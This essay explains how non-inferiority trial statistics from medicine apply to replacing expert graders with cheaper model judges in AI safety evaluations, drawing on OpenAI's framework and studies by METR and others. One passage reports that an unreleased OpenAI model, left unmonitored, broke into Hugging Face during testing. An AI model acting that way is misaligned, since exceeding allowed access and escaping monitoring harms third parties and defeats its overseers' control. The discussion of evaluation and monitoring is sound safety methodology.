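# Showing that a cheaper AI safety evaluation is no worse than the expensive one

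## The claim that a cheaper evaluation is no worse, and how medicine tests such claims

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does or could do something dangerous. Testers elicit behaviour from the system, for instance by sending it requests for help with a weapon. A person or a program then grades the answers, and the grades lead to a verdict, such as a decision to release the system. The evaluation protocol is the whole process from test to verdict. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so developers and auditors increasingly use software for part or all of the grading. They claim or assume that the cheaper procedure is no worse than the one it replaces. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority claim, and medical researchers have spent decades working out how to establish one.

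Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers that a new model gave to questions about toxic chemicals. (The figures in this example are invented to give a sense of scale.) If two chemists each spend ten minutes on every answer, the grading takes about 333 hours and costs $50,000 at $150 an hour. The chemists know whether a synthesis would work and can notice hazards that the grading instructions leave out, but they get tired and sometimes disagree. The developer could instead use a model judge, a language model that grades the outputs of an AI system. It costs $50 at five cents an answer, finishes within an hour, and can run again on every later version of the model. But it may mistake a fluent, useless recipe for a working one, or fail to flag a working one because the wording is unfamiliar.

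The chemists' procedure is the reference protocol here, and the model judge's is the candidate protocol. A hybrid protocol would have the judge clear the easy cases and the chemists read only the rest. Two numbers describe a protocol's performance: sensitivity, the share of real failures it catches, and specificity, the share of harmless cases it passes. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, lists "same performance but cheaper" among the standard contributions a computing paper can make. A price list is enough to show that a protocol is cheaper, but showing that it performs the same requires an experiment.

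### Automated tests and expert review in current practice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) combines cheap evaluations with expensive ones. The company uses the framework to decide whether a model's biological and chemical, cyber or self-improvement capabilities call for stronger safeguards. "Scalable Evaluations" are automated tests of proxies for a dangerous capability. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that the company picks in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. "Deep Dives" provide further evidence to validate the automated findings, and they include red-teaming by human experts (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour), expert consultations and laboratory studies. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains that its testing has to be fast enough to keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which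 come without a major new training run.

Every model covered by the framework goes through the automated suite before deployment. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group can skip the deep dive. Some models can therefore pass mainly on automated evidence, and confidence in that evidence depends on deep dives that experts did on other models. In April 2025 OpenAI published the first system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) under this version of the framework. It reported the group's finding that o3 and o4-mini fell short of the "High" threshold in every category.

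This arrangement implies a non-inferiority claim, though OpenAI does not put it in those terms. The main text of the framework does not set a maximum acceptable disagreement between automated tests and experts, or describe a study to measure it. The framework's list of what OpenAI will publish about each major deployment covers the scope of testing, the capability evaluations and the reasoning behind the decision, but not a comparison of the two forms of evaluation. A deep dive that follows a worrying automated score can expose a false alarm, but only deep dives on models with reassuring scores could expose dangers that the automated tests missed. OpenAI calls for "periodic" deep dives but does not specify how often they happen or on which models.

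*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework. The company had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. Whatever caused that underestimate, the episode shows why missed dangers matter so much when comparing a cheaper evaluation with an expensive one, because a result that understates the danger also weakens the precautions that depend on it.

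Expert work has continued. In September 2026, after further evaluations, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level under the existing framework, as announced in *Path to Astra*. In November, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

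### Why "no significant difference" does not show sameness

Suppose the developer with the 1,000 chemistry answers does run a comparison, using 40 harmful answers. The chemists review 20 and catch 18, and the model judge reviews the other 20 and catches 14. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such small counts, gives a p-value of 0.24, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two protocols were equally sensitive. Researchers conventionally call any p-value above 0.05 "not significant", so the developer could correctly write that it found no significant difference between the model judge and expert review.

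Yet the judge missed six harmful answers in 20, while the chemists missed two. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain this comparison is. It is a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of many repetitions of the study. Here the interval for the loss of sensitivity runs from about −4 to 44 percentage points, so the judge might be slightly better than the chemists, or it might miss 44 more harmful answers in every hundred. With 400 answers in each group and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 15 to 25 points, and the difference would be clear.

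Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned against treating a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. They considered this a far greater problem than treating every significant result as important. The mistake favors anyone who wants to replace an expensive protocol, because a smaller study is more likely to find no significant difference. Even a coin toss could pass as no worse than chemists, since if the chemists catch nine harmful answers out of ten and the coin flags five out of another ten, the p-value is 0.14.

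### The logic of a non-inferiority trial

Medicine ran into this problem because a somewhat weaker treatment can still be worth having. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, give the example of a drug to prevent tuberculosis, where investigators might accept slightly less benefit in return for a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects. When a model judge replaces chemists, the corresponding advantages are lower cost and greater speed.

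Regulators have published guidance on running and interpreting these trials. The current US text is *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), final guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It covers when such a trial can give an interpretable result, how to choose the acceptable loss and how to test against it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a draft counterpart, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which one of its working parties agreed on 24 October 2025. It is intended to replace two older texts, from 2000 and 2005. Public consultation closed on 31 May 2026, and in August the agency's status page, EMA's *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials*, still listed the text as a draft. However, another agency page, EMA's *Switching between superiority and non-inferiority*, already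 describes the text from 2000 as superseded. Both guidelines concern medicines and do not bind anyone evaluating AI systems, but their statistical reasoning does not depend on the subject being a drug.

An ordinary trial starts from the null hypothesis that two treatments do not differ, and the investigator tries to reject it. A non-inferiority trial turns this round. Let *L* be the loss, meaning the sensitivity of the reference protocol minus the sensitivity of the candidate. Let Δ be the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss at which the candidate still counts as no worse. The hypotheses are then:

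- Null hypothesis: *L* ≥ Δ (the candidate is worse by at least the margin).
- Alternative hypothesis: *L* < Δ (any loss is smaller than the margin).

The null hypothesis is that the candidate is unacceptably worse. The investigator computes a 95% confidence interval for *L* and rejects the null hypothesis only if the interval's upper limit is below Δ. The EMA explains that this rule limits the risk of falsely declaring non-inferiority to 2.5%. Clinical papers usually subtract in the other direction, new treatment minus old, so the margin becomes −Δ and the equivalent test is whether the lower limit is above it.

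Schumi and Wittes point out that the margin in a non-inferiority trial is part of the analysis itself. An investigator who changes it after seeing the results can therefore reach a different conclusion from the same data. In a trial meant to show that a treatment is better, investigators choose the sample size based on the difference they expect, but they don't use that expected difference in the analysis.

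If the developer sets a margin of 5 percentage points, a small study no longer helps the person making the claim. The study with 20 answers in each group fails because its interval reaches 44, far above the margin. It would fail even if the judge had caught 18 out of 20, as many as the chemists, because the interval would still run from about −19 to 19. With 400 answers in each group and 360 caught in each, the interval would run from about −4 to 4, and the claim would succeed.

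The table shows four results the developer might get with the same margin. A positive number means the judge catches fewer harmful answers than the chemists do.

| 95% interval for the loss, in percentage points | What the developer may say |
|---|---|
| −2 to 3 | The judge is non-inferior. The data do not settle which protocol is better. |
| 1 to 4 | The judge is non-inferior, and it is also worse than the chemists, by less than the margin. |
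| −3 to 9 | The study is inconclusive. The judge may be better than the chemists or unacceptably worse. |
| 7 to 13 | The judge is worse by more than the margin. |

With an interval from 1 to 4, the model judge is both worse than the experts and non-inferior to them, because "non-inferior" is short for "not unacceptably worse". Schumi and Wittes describe the same case with a margin of 3 and a new drug that scores between 1.5 and 2.7 points below the old one. A developer with such a result could defend switching to the model judge, but could not claim that it is as good as the experts.

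People misreport the interval from −3 to 9 most often. It includes zero, so there is "no significant difference", but it also includes losses well beyond the margin, so non-inferiority is not established. The judge has not been shown to be inferior either. The developer has to collect more data or keep using the chemists.

### Superiority, equivalence and the conditions behind a passing result

If the whole interval lay below zero, say from −6 to −1, the developer could claim superiority, meaning that the judge catches more than the chemists do. Investigators may test for non-inferiority first and then for superiority on the same interval, with no statistical penalty for testing twice. They may also fall back on non-inferiority after failing to show superiority, but only if they had already fixed the margin. A developer that failed to show its judge beats the experts cannot then choose a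 margin to fit the result.

Equivalence is a stricter, two-sided claim. The whole interval must lie between −Δ and +Δ, so a candidate can fail by doing too well. Drug makers test for equivalence to show that a generic drug matches the original or that successive lots of a vaccine are consistent. Catching more harmful answers is welcome, so non-inferiority is the natural test of sensitivity. Equivalence matters more when a developer tracks a failure rate from one model to the next. If a model judge replaces the chemists between two models and flags more answers than they did, the newer model will look more dangerous even if it behaves the same as the older one.

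Drug regulators often use the same arithmetic to answer a different question. According to the EMA, the typical aim is to show indirectly that a new drug is better than no treatment, in cases where giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The new drug can meet that aim without matching the old one. A developer who replaces chemists with a judge is making a stronger claim, which regulators call relative efficacy, that the candidate keeps all but an acceptable part of what the reference protocol achieves. A successful trial does not settle the regulator's decision, which also depends on the quality of the study and the balance of benefits and risks. The same caution seems right for a safety team.

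A passing interval also depends on two conditions that can't be checked from the interval itself. Investigators must justify the margin on grounds other than the result it would produce. The comparison must also have assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference if one exists. (This is a property of the study, separate from a grader's sensitivity, which is the share of failures it catches.) Schumi and Wittes imagine a trial in which botched randomisation leaves both groups with the same half-and-half mixture of the two drugs. The groups will look alike whatever the drugs do, and the new drug will probably pass. A test of a model judge has the same problem if its harmful answers are so blatant that any grader would catch them. Carelessness therefore tends to help an investigator trying to show that something is no worse, though it usually hurts one trying to show that something is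 better.

Constancy is the assumption that a protocol performs now as it did when investigators validated it. In medicine, this assumption may not hold because an established drug may no longer work as well as it did in the trials that proved its value. Similarly, it may not hold for a model judge whenever the provider updates the model, or when the next AI system writes harmful answers in a style new to the judge.

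Even if every comparison is sound, quality can fall over a series of substitutions that each pass against the one before, a problem called biocreep. If drug B proves non-inferior to drug A, and drug C then proves non-inferior to drug B, C may still be much weaker than A. With a margin of 5 points, a developer who replaces the chemists with a judge, and then twice switches to a cheaper judge, could end up almost 15 points below the chemists even though every comparison passed.

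## What the two protocols must agree on

A non-inferiority margin applies to one measure of performance at a time. With the chemists, that measure was sensitivity. But a developer who says that a model judge "matches expert review" could mean any of four things:

- The judge gives each output the same label as the experts.
- It finds the same failures.
- It produces the same estimate of how often the system fails.
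- It leads to the same release decision.

Success on one of these does not imply success on another. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them unsafe, and experts label every one correctly. A judge that misses 50 of the unsafe outputs and makes no other error is 99.5% accurate. That is half a percentage point below the experts, and with this many outputs the upper limit of the 95% interval for the difference is below 0.7 points. The judge therefore passes a one-point margin on accuracy, although it missed half the unsafe outputs. Its accuracy stays high because 9,900 of the outputs are harmless and easy to label correctly, so even a judge that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate.

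The table compares this judge with four others, all invented. The developer releases the system only if the estimated failure rate is below 1%. The experts estimate the rate at exactly 1%, so they would hold the system back.

| The judge's errors | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Estimated failure rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 50 failures | 99.5% | 50% | 0.5% | Release |
| Misses 50 failures, flags 50 harmless outputs | 99% | 50% | 1% | Hold |
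| Misses no failures, flags 300 harmless outputs | 97% | 100% | 4% | Hold |
| Misses 1 failure | 99.99% | 99% | 0.99% | Release |
| Flags nothing | 99% | 0% | 0% | Release |

A judge with 50 misses and 50 false alarms gets the failure rate exactly right because its errors cancel. If a judge flags *b* outputs that the experts pass, and passes *c* outputs that the experts flag, their labels differ on a fraction (*b* + *c*)/*N* of the *N* outputs, but their failure rates differ by only |*b* − *c*|/*N*. Two graders that rarely disagree must therefore have similar failure rates, but graders can also have similar rates while disagreeing on many outputs.

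The judge that misses a single failure is nearly perfect on every other measure but still reverses the decision, because the true rate is right at the limit. If the limit were 5%, all five judges would lead to the same decision as the experts, including the one that flags nothing. Matching the experts' release decisions is therefore weak evidence for a judge if none of those decisions was close.

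The kind of match required depends on how the developer uses the result. A developer who wants to fix a hazard needs to see the individual failures. One who publishes a failure rate can use a judge that misses half the failures, as long as that share is known, because doubling the count gives the correct rate. This correction fails when the share varies between systems. If an older model produces 100 unsafe outputs and the judge catches 50, while a newer model produces 80 and the judge catches 70, the newer model will look more dangerous even though it is safer.

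### Which part of the protocol a substitution changes

A protocol produces behaviour, grades it and interprets the grades, and a substitution can change any of these three parts. Replacing the chemists with a judge that reads the same answers changes only the grading, so the developer can compare two labels for every answer and attribute any difference to the graders. A developer who keeps the labels but raises the acceptable failure rate from 1% to 5% changes only the interpretation.

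OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives differ in all three parts. If two such protocols disagree, it is hard to tell which part caused it, and even if they agree, errors in different parts may have cancelled out.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing only the grader. They studied Garak, an open-source scanner that sends adversarial prompts to a model and reports the share of attacks that succeed. Most of Garak's built-in graders are simple rules that look for particular words or patterns. The researchers collected about 23,000 responses from three models and graded each response twice, once with Garak's default graders and once with a model judge, Grok-4.1. The two gradings disagreed on more than 5% of cases in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories. Where disagreement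 was highest, the reported success rate depends at least as much on the choice of grader as on the model being tested.

Neither grader was a human expert, so their disagreement alone does not show which one was wrong. Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 unstable categories. The default graders matched its labels 72% of the time, and the model judge matched them 89% of the time. The results varied widely by category. On prompts that ask for malware, the default grader matched 21% of the labels and the judge matched 95%, but the default grader did better in four categories. Replacing 17 of the default graders with the judge gave slightly higher accuracy than replacing them all.

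There is less evidence that GPT-5.2's own labels are accurate. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 counted an attack as successful and the researcher did not. The accuracy figures also combine missed attacks with false alarms, as in the 10,000-output example, so they do not show which grader misses fewer attacks. The study is good evidence that changing a grader can change a safety result, but much weaker evidence about how well any of these graders would match experts.

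### Automatic scoring and human review of code

Software allows a more direct comparison between a cheap measure and the outcome it stands for. A developer can grade AI-written code by running automated tests or by asking an experienced programmer whether the project should accept it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small trial of both methods on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge into the project as it stood, although four had passed the tests. METR estimated that those four needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the projects' own programmers had spent on the same tasks.

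In that trial, METR's own researchers reviewed the code. A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that scores code with automated tests. Even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The automated success rate was about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate.

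Almost all the errors were patches that passed the tests but that maintainers would reject. METR also showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The gap appeared to be growing by about 10 points a year, but METR considers the evidence weak, and the trend was no longer significant when the analysis included only the leading model at each date. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different now.

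Part of the gap exists because the tests check whether the code works, while maintainers also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR adds that the models had a single attempt with no feedback, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. Still, maintainers rejected some patches because the code did not solve the problem or broke something else, which tests are supposed to catch.

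Whether an inflated score is dangerous depends on how the score is used. If a developer is testing whether a model could carry out harmful programming work, overstating its ability leads to unnecessary precautions. The same error leads the developer to accept faulty code when the test is meant to show whether AI-written code is fit to run.

### Biology questions and a laboratory trial

Evaluations of biological risk often rely on written questions about laboratory work, though the concern is whether someone could do the work. Replacing a laboratory test with written questions changes both how testers elicit the behaviour and how they grade it.

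AI models have helped beginners a great deal on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience eight sets of problems, some of which allowed many hours of work. Participants with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The group with language models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

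In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models with their safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks in a physical laboratory that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

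This result leaves open whether the models made a difference. The interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so it includes both a large reduction and a more than twofold increase. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the team devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

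The trial is evidence against a benefit as large as the written tests suggested. Its interval for the main outcome ends at 2.62, just below the start of the interval of Zhang and colleagues. The comparison is rough because accuracy on questions and completion of laboratory work are different outcomes. But the result was also lower than people had predicted for the laboratory setting specifically. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict it. The median prediction was that 27% of the people with models would succeed, and the virologists among them expected 40%. Evidently, an expert's opinion about what a test score means can be wrong in the same direction as the score.

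If the trial is right, the written tests overstated the danger, and relying on them would have led to too much caution. But a trial can also understate the danger. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a reflection by one of the trial's researchers, points out that such a trial measures people's skill at using a model as well as the model's ability. Many participants may have been slow to learn, and 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which could remove that obstacle even if novices' practical skills stay the same, so the gap seen in 2025 is a poor guide to the gap today.

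METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, which is more than the estimated $0.4 million to create one leading set of biology questions but less than the estimated $2.9 million for another. Question sets save money because a developer can reuse them on every new model. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The post proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the question-based tests that developers run in between.

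### When the experts disagree or are wrong

Real reviewers are not always right, although the 10,000-output example assumed they were. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google team and outside advisers combine written tests, model judges and expert review. It treats expert review as the highest-quality check, but reports that two physicians rating the same material commonly diverge by 30–40% or more.

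METR's maintainers were inconsistent too. They reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Without this adjustment, the gap between automated tests and maintainers would be 35 points instead of 24. The adjustment is reasonable, but it assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never approve a bad one.

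An imperfect reference can make a better candidate look worse. Suppose the experts catch only 80 of 100 unsafe outputs, while a new judge catches 95, including 76 that the experts caught and 19 that they missed. Neither raises any false alarms. A developer who treats the experts' labels as the truth will conclude that the judge caught 76 of 80 failures and raised 19 false alarms. Because the experts score 100% against their own labels, the judge appears five points less sensitive than they are, when it is actually 15 points more sensitive. A candidate can at best tie with the reference on this measure, and a second judge that missed exactly the same 20 outputs as the experts would get a perfect score.

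Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, also warn that people and models may seem to agree because they share biases. They compared 11 models with human labels on 20 datasets, using Cohen's kappa for tasks with fixed categories. Kappa is 0 when two graders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. (The judge that misses half the failures in the 10,000-output example would score 0.66.) Agreement was among the lowest on toxicity and safety. On one set of safety ratings, GPT-4o scored −0.24, which is worse than chance. But individual human raters scored only 0.27 against their own group's combined verdict, so the human labels were a weak standard. Some of the models' low scores also came from refusals, which the researchers replaced with random labels. These models are now old, but the same human labels would be just as weak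 a standard for newer ones.

A raw agreement rate between a model judge and experts means little unless we know how often the experts agree with each other. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to questions in their fields. Model judges agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%, when picking at random would give about 50%. The 64% would match what a colleague could do if two psychologists agreed with each other 65% of the time, but it would be a poor result if they agreed 90% of the time.

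A consistent bias does not average out over many cases the way random disagreement tends to. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, examined nearly 50,000 cases in which a user had compared two chatbot answers. Users preferred an answer that refused on ethical grounds only 8% of the time, while GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred it 31% of the time. After controlling for factors such as length, Pasch found no such leniency by GPT-4o towards refusals that cited a technical limitation. Pasch does not claim that the users were right; they wanted answers, and a safety reviewer might well agree with GPT-4o. A developer who claims that a judge "matches humans" therefore has to specify which humans and what they were assessing.

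### The case for automation, and when it needs independent truth

Disagreement among experts strengthens the case for automation. If two physicians often differ, we may lose less by replacing one with a model than the phrase "expert review" suggests. A judge model whose version is fixed also applies the same instructions to every output.

Coverage may be the bigger advantage. Suppose the experts have time to read only 500 of the 10,000 outputs, chosen at random. Even if they make no mistakes, they will find only about five of the 100 unsafe ones. A judge that reads every output but misses half the failures will find 50, which makes it far more useful to a developer who wants to find and fix failures.

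The experts still estimate the failure rate better. If they find five failures in 500 outputs, their estimate is 1%, with an interval from roughly 0.4% to 2.3%, which is wide but centred on the true rate. The judge's interval would be much narrower, but centred on the wrong rate of 0.5%. A consistent judge can also be wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

Sometimes the evaluation is meant to match human judgement itself. If the question is whether maintainers would accept a patch, a developer can remedy an unreliable answer by asking more maintainers. Whether a synthesis works is a question of fact, though, and a panel of chemists could agree on the wrong answer. A developer needs evidence independent of both protocols when the verdict concerns a fact and the experts often err, when the judge may make the same mistakes as the experts, or when the claim is that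 the judge outperforms them. Hong and colleagues had such evidence because their laboratory samples were measured by staff who did not know which group each participant belonged to. Planted failures, which are test cases the developer already knows to be unsafe, are a cheaper source.

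## How much worse is acceptable

Almost any model judge will pass if the margin is wide enough, so the margin needs a justification that outsiders can check. The FDA's guidance for drug trials bases the margin on two quantities. M1 is the whole effect that investigators can trust the established drug to have in the new trial, compared with no treatment, and it comes from past evidence. M2 is the largest acceptable loss of that effect. It comes from a judgement about what the loss would mean for patients, and it can never exceed M1.

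Suppose that in earlier trials 10% of patients died on a placebo and 6% on the established drug. (The figures here and in the examples that follow are invented.) The benefit is 4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.5 to 5.5. Investigators would set M1 at 2.5 points, since the true benefit may be that small. If a new drug could be 3 points worse than the old one, it might be no better than a placebo. A drug that is certainly less than 2.5 points worse must do some good, but perhaps very little, so investigators choose a smaller margin, M2. They often set it to preserve half the effect, which here gives 1.25 points. This convention is partly practical, because ruling out a smaller loss would take a much larger trial.

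### Why half the experts' advantage is too much to lose

In an AI evaluation, the counterpart of a placebo is a method that costs the developer almost nothing, such as a keyword filter, which flags any answer containing a word from a fixed list. Suppose the filter catches 30% of severe failures, while experts catch 90%, with a lower confidence limit of 84%. M1 is then 84 − 30 = 54 points, because a judge that might be 54 points worse than the experts might be no better than the filter. This treats the filter's 30% as exact, and any uncertainty about it would make M1 smaller.

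M1 is most useful as a ceiling on the margin when the experts are not much better than the keyword filter. If the experts caught 70% of severe failures, with a lower limit of 58%, and the filter caught 55%, M1 would be only 3 points (58 minus 55). Even a five-point margin could then accept a judge that catches fewer severe failures than the filter.

With an M1 of 54 points, preserving half the effect would allow a loss of 27 points. If the experts catch 90% of severe failures, the judge could catch as few as 63%, missing 37 in every hundred where the experts miss 10. Few people would call that "no worse". Losing half the effect was tolerable in the drug example because the whole effect was small.

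The 27-point margin also depends on how weak the filter is. Against a better filter that catches 60%, M1 is 24 points, and half of that is 12. Against no review at all, M1 is 84 points, and half is 42. The margin more than triples between these two cases, even though the experts, the judge and the harm from a missed failure stay the same. A developer could therefore get a larger margin by choosing a weaker filter, so M2 has to be based on the consequences of missing a failure.

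### From consequences to a number

If the developer expects 40 severe failures a year, experts who catch 90% of them will miss four. A five-point margin allows two more misses, and a 27-point margin allows about eleven more. People who know what a severe failure does can debate whether two more misses a year would be tolerable much more easily than they can debate a percentage.

The developer can also calculate the margin from the number of extra misses it can accept. If it can accept *k* more misses a year and expects *F* failures a year, the margin is *k*/*F*. Two more misses out of 40 failures gives a margin of five percentage points. If the system becomes ten times as busy and failures rise to 400, keeping the limit at two extra misses reduces the margin to half a point. A margin that small may require more test cases than anyone can produce. In that case the comparison can't justify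 replacing the expensive evaluation, and widening the margin to make the study feasible would only hide this.

Two more misses a year is an average, and the chance of a bad year rises faster than the average does. If misses are independent, experts who miss 10% of failures will miss ten or more of a year's 40 failures about once in 200 years, while a judge that misses 15% will do so about once in 15 years. A developer who could cope with six misses in a year but not ten should take this into account.

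How much a missed failure matters depends on whether it is caught before it does harm. If monitoring after release stops three out of four missed failures in time, two more misses a year mean one more harmful event every two years. This assumes the monitor is as good at catching the failures the judge misses as it is at catching others. A monitor built on the same model as the judge may well miss the same failures. The margin should also be tighter if the harm is irreversible or falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

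### Separate margins for separate errors

When severe failures are rare, losing five points of specificity causes far more errors than losing five points of sensitivity. Suppose 40 of 10,000 answers are severe failures and the other 9,960 are harmless. Losing five points of sensitivity adds two misses, while losing five points of specificity adds 498 false alarms. Having the two chemists from the earlier example check those false alarms at $50 an answer would cost about $25,000. False alarms can also delay the release of a safe system, and reviewers who see hundreds of them may stop reading carefully.

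With separate margins for missed failures and false alarms, a judge has to pass on both. If a developer instead priced each kind of error and set one margin for the total cost, a judge could make up for missed failures by raising fewer false alarms, and a saving of $25,000 might offset several severe failures. The margin for false alarms can be much wider, but it is still needed because a judge that flags every answer has perfect sensitivity and is useless.

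Averaging over severity causes a similar problem. Suppose there are also 400 minor failures, and the experts catch 90% of each kind: 36 severe and 360 minor, or 396 in all. A judge that catches 20 severe failures and 376 minor ones also catches 396. Its overall sensitivity is the same as the experts', although it misses half the severe failures. A developer could prevent this by setting a margin for each level, for instance:

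| Severity | Failures a year | Extra misses accepted | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 2 | 5 points |
| Moderate | 200 | 20 | 10 points |
| Minor | 400 | 80 | 20 points |

A developer may decide that no loss is acceptable for some errors, such as failing to notice working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands. The margin is then zero, and the non-inferiority test becomes a test of superiority. A judge exactly as good as the experts would pass it only about 2.5% of the time, however large the study. Even a perfect score on test cases doesn't prove that there is no loss. A judge that catches all 60 harmful answers in a test could still miss up to about 5% of such answers in general.

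The developer can require the judge to beat the experts on these harms, or keep the experts and add the judge as a second check. With the judge added, the review misses no more cases than before, as long as the experts read just as carefully. The experts already miss some cases, and "no loss is acceptable" means that saving money is not a good enough reason to miss more.

### What the savings may buy

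In medicine, the patient who bears the loss from a slightly weaker drug usually gets its other benefits as well. With a cheaper evaluation, the developer often gets the savings, while a missed failure may injure someone with no connection to the developer. Savings alone are therefore a weak argument for a wide margin.

The best reply is that the money saved can pay for wider testing, which matters most when the danger is rare. Suppose a system produces a dangerous answer once in every 5,000 requests. Experts who catch 90% of such answers but can afford to read only 1,000 answers have about a 16% chance of finding at least one. A judge that catches only 60% but reads 20,000 answers has about a 91% chance. At the earlier prices, the judge would also cost $1,000 instead of $50,000. A five-point margin for grading would rule out the judge's protocol, although it is far more likely to expose the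 danger.

This argument holds only if the judge's misses are more or less random. If the judge never recognises this kind of answer, reading more of them won't help. The developer also has to do the extra testing, and a developer who keeps the savings instead has only the weaker argument. Making the larger test part of the candidate protocol holds the developer to this. The two protocols can then be compared on their chance of finding the danger. If the judge's protocol has the higher chance, the developer can claim superiority and needs no allowance for a loss.

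### Margins that researchers have used

Several published methods for replacing human labellers contain a margin or something that looks like one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes the alt-test, which checks whether a model agrees with a group of human labellers about as well as each member of the group does. Its margin, ε (epsilon), favours the model. At 0.2, the items on which a human does better than the model can outnumber those on which the model does better by up to 20 in every hundred.

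As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.1 for replacing crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled labellers such as trained students, and 0.2 for experts, the same values they used in their own experiments. The values rise mainly because replacing more expensive people saves more money. They also found that the choice of ε affects the result mostly between 0.05 and 0.3. Below that range nearly every model they tried failed on nearly every dataset, and above it nearly every model passed. This shows where the test can distinguish between models, but not how much loss would be harmless.

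For safety work, this rule of thumb is backwards. It gives a model that replaces chemists twice the allowance of one that replaces crowd-workers, although chemists' mistakes can be more serious. Chemists are expensive because few other people can tell whether a synthesis would work. The smaller ε for crowd-workers is easier to defend, because unreliable labellers set a low standard and a generous ε would let a poor model meet it. Calderon and colleagues also accept any value that a researcher can justify, and they suggest considering how serious mistakes would be, which a safety team fails to do if it takes 0.2 from the rule of thumb.

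An ε of 0.2, the allowance meant for replacing experts, can approve a judge that catches no harmful answers. Suppose three experts label 100 answers without error, ten of the answers are harmful, and the judge flags nothing. Each expert beats the judge on the ten harmful answers and ties with it on the other 90, so the difference is 0.1. With ε at 0.2, the judge passes against all three experts, with p-values below 0.001. With ε at 0.1, the allowance for crowd-workers, it fails. Calderon and colleagues offer an adjustment for data in which one label is rare, and a safety team should use it. On their own data, an ε of 0.2 did exclude some judges. When they prompted six models without worked examples, none passed on two of the three datasets that experts had labelled.

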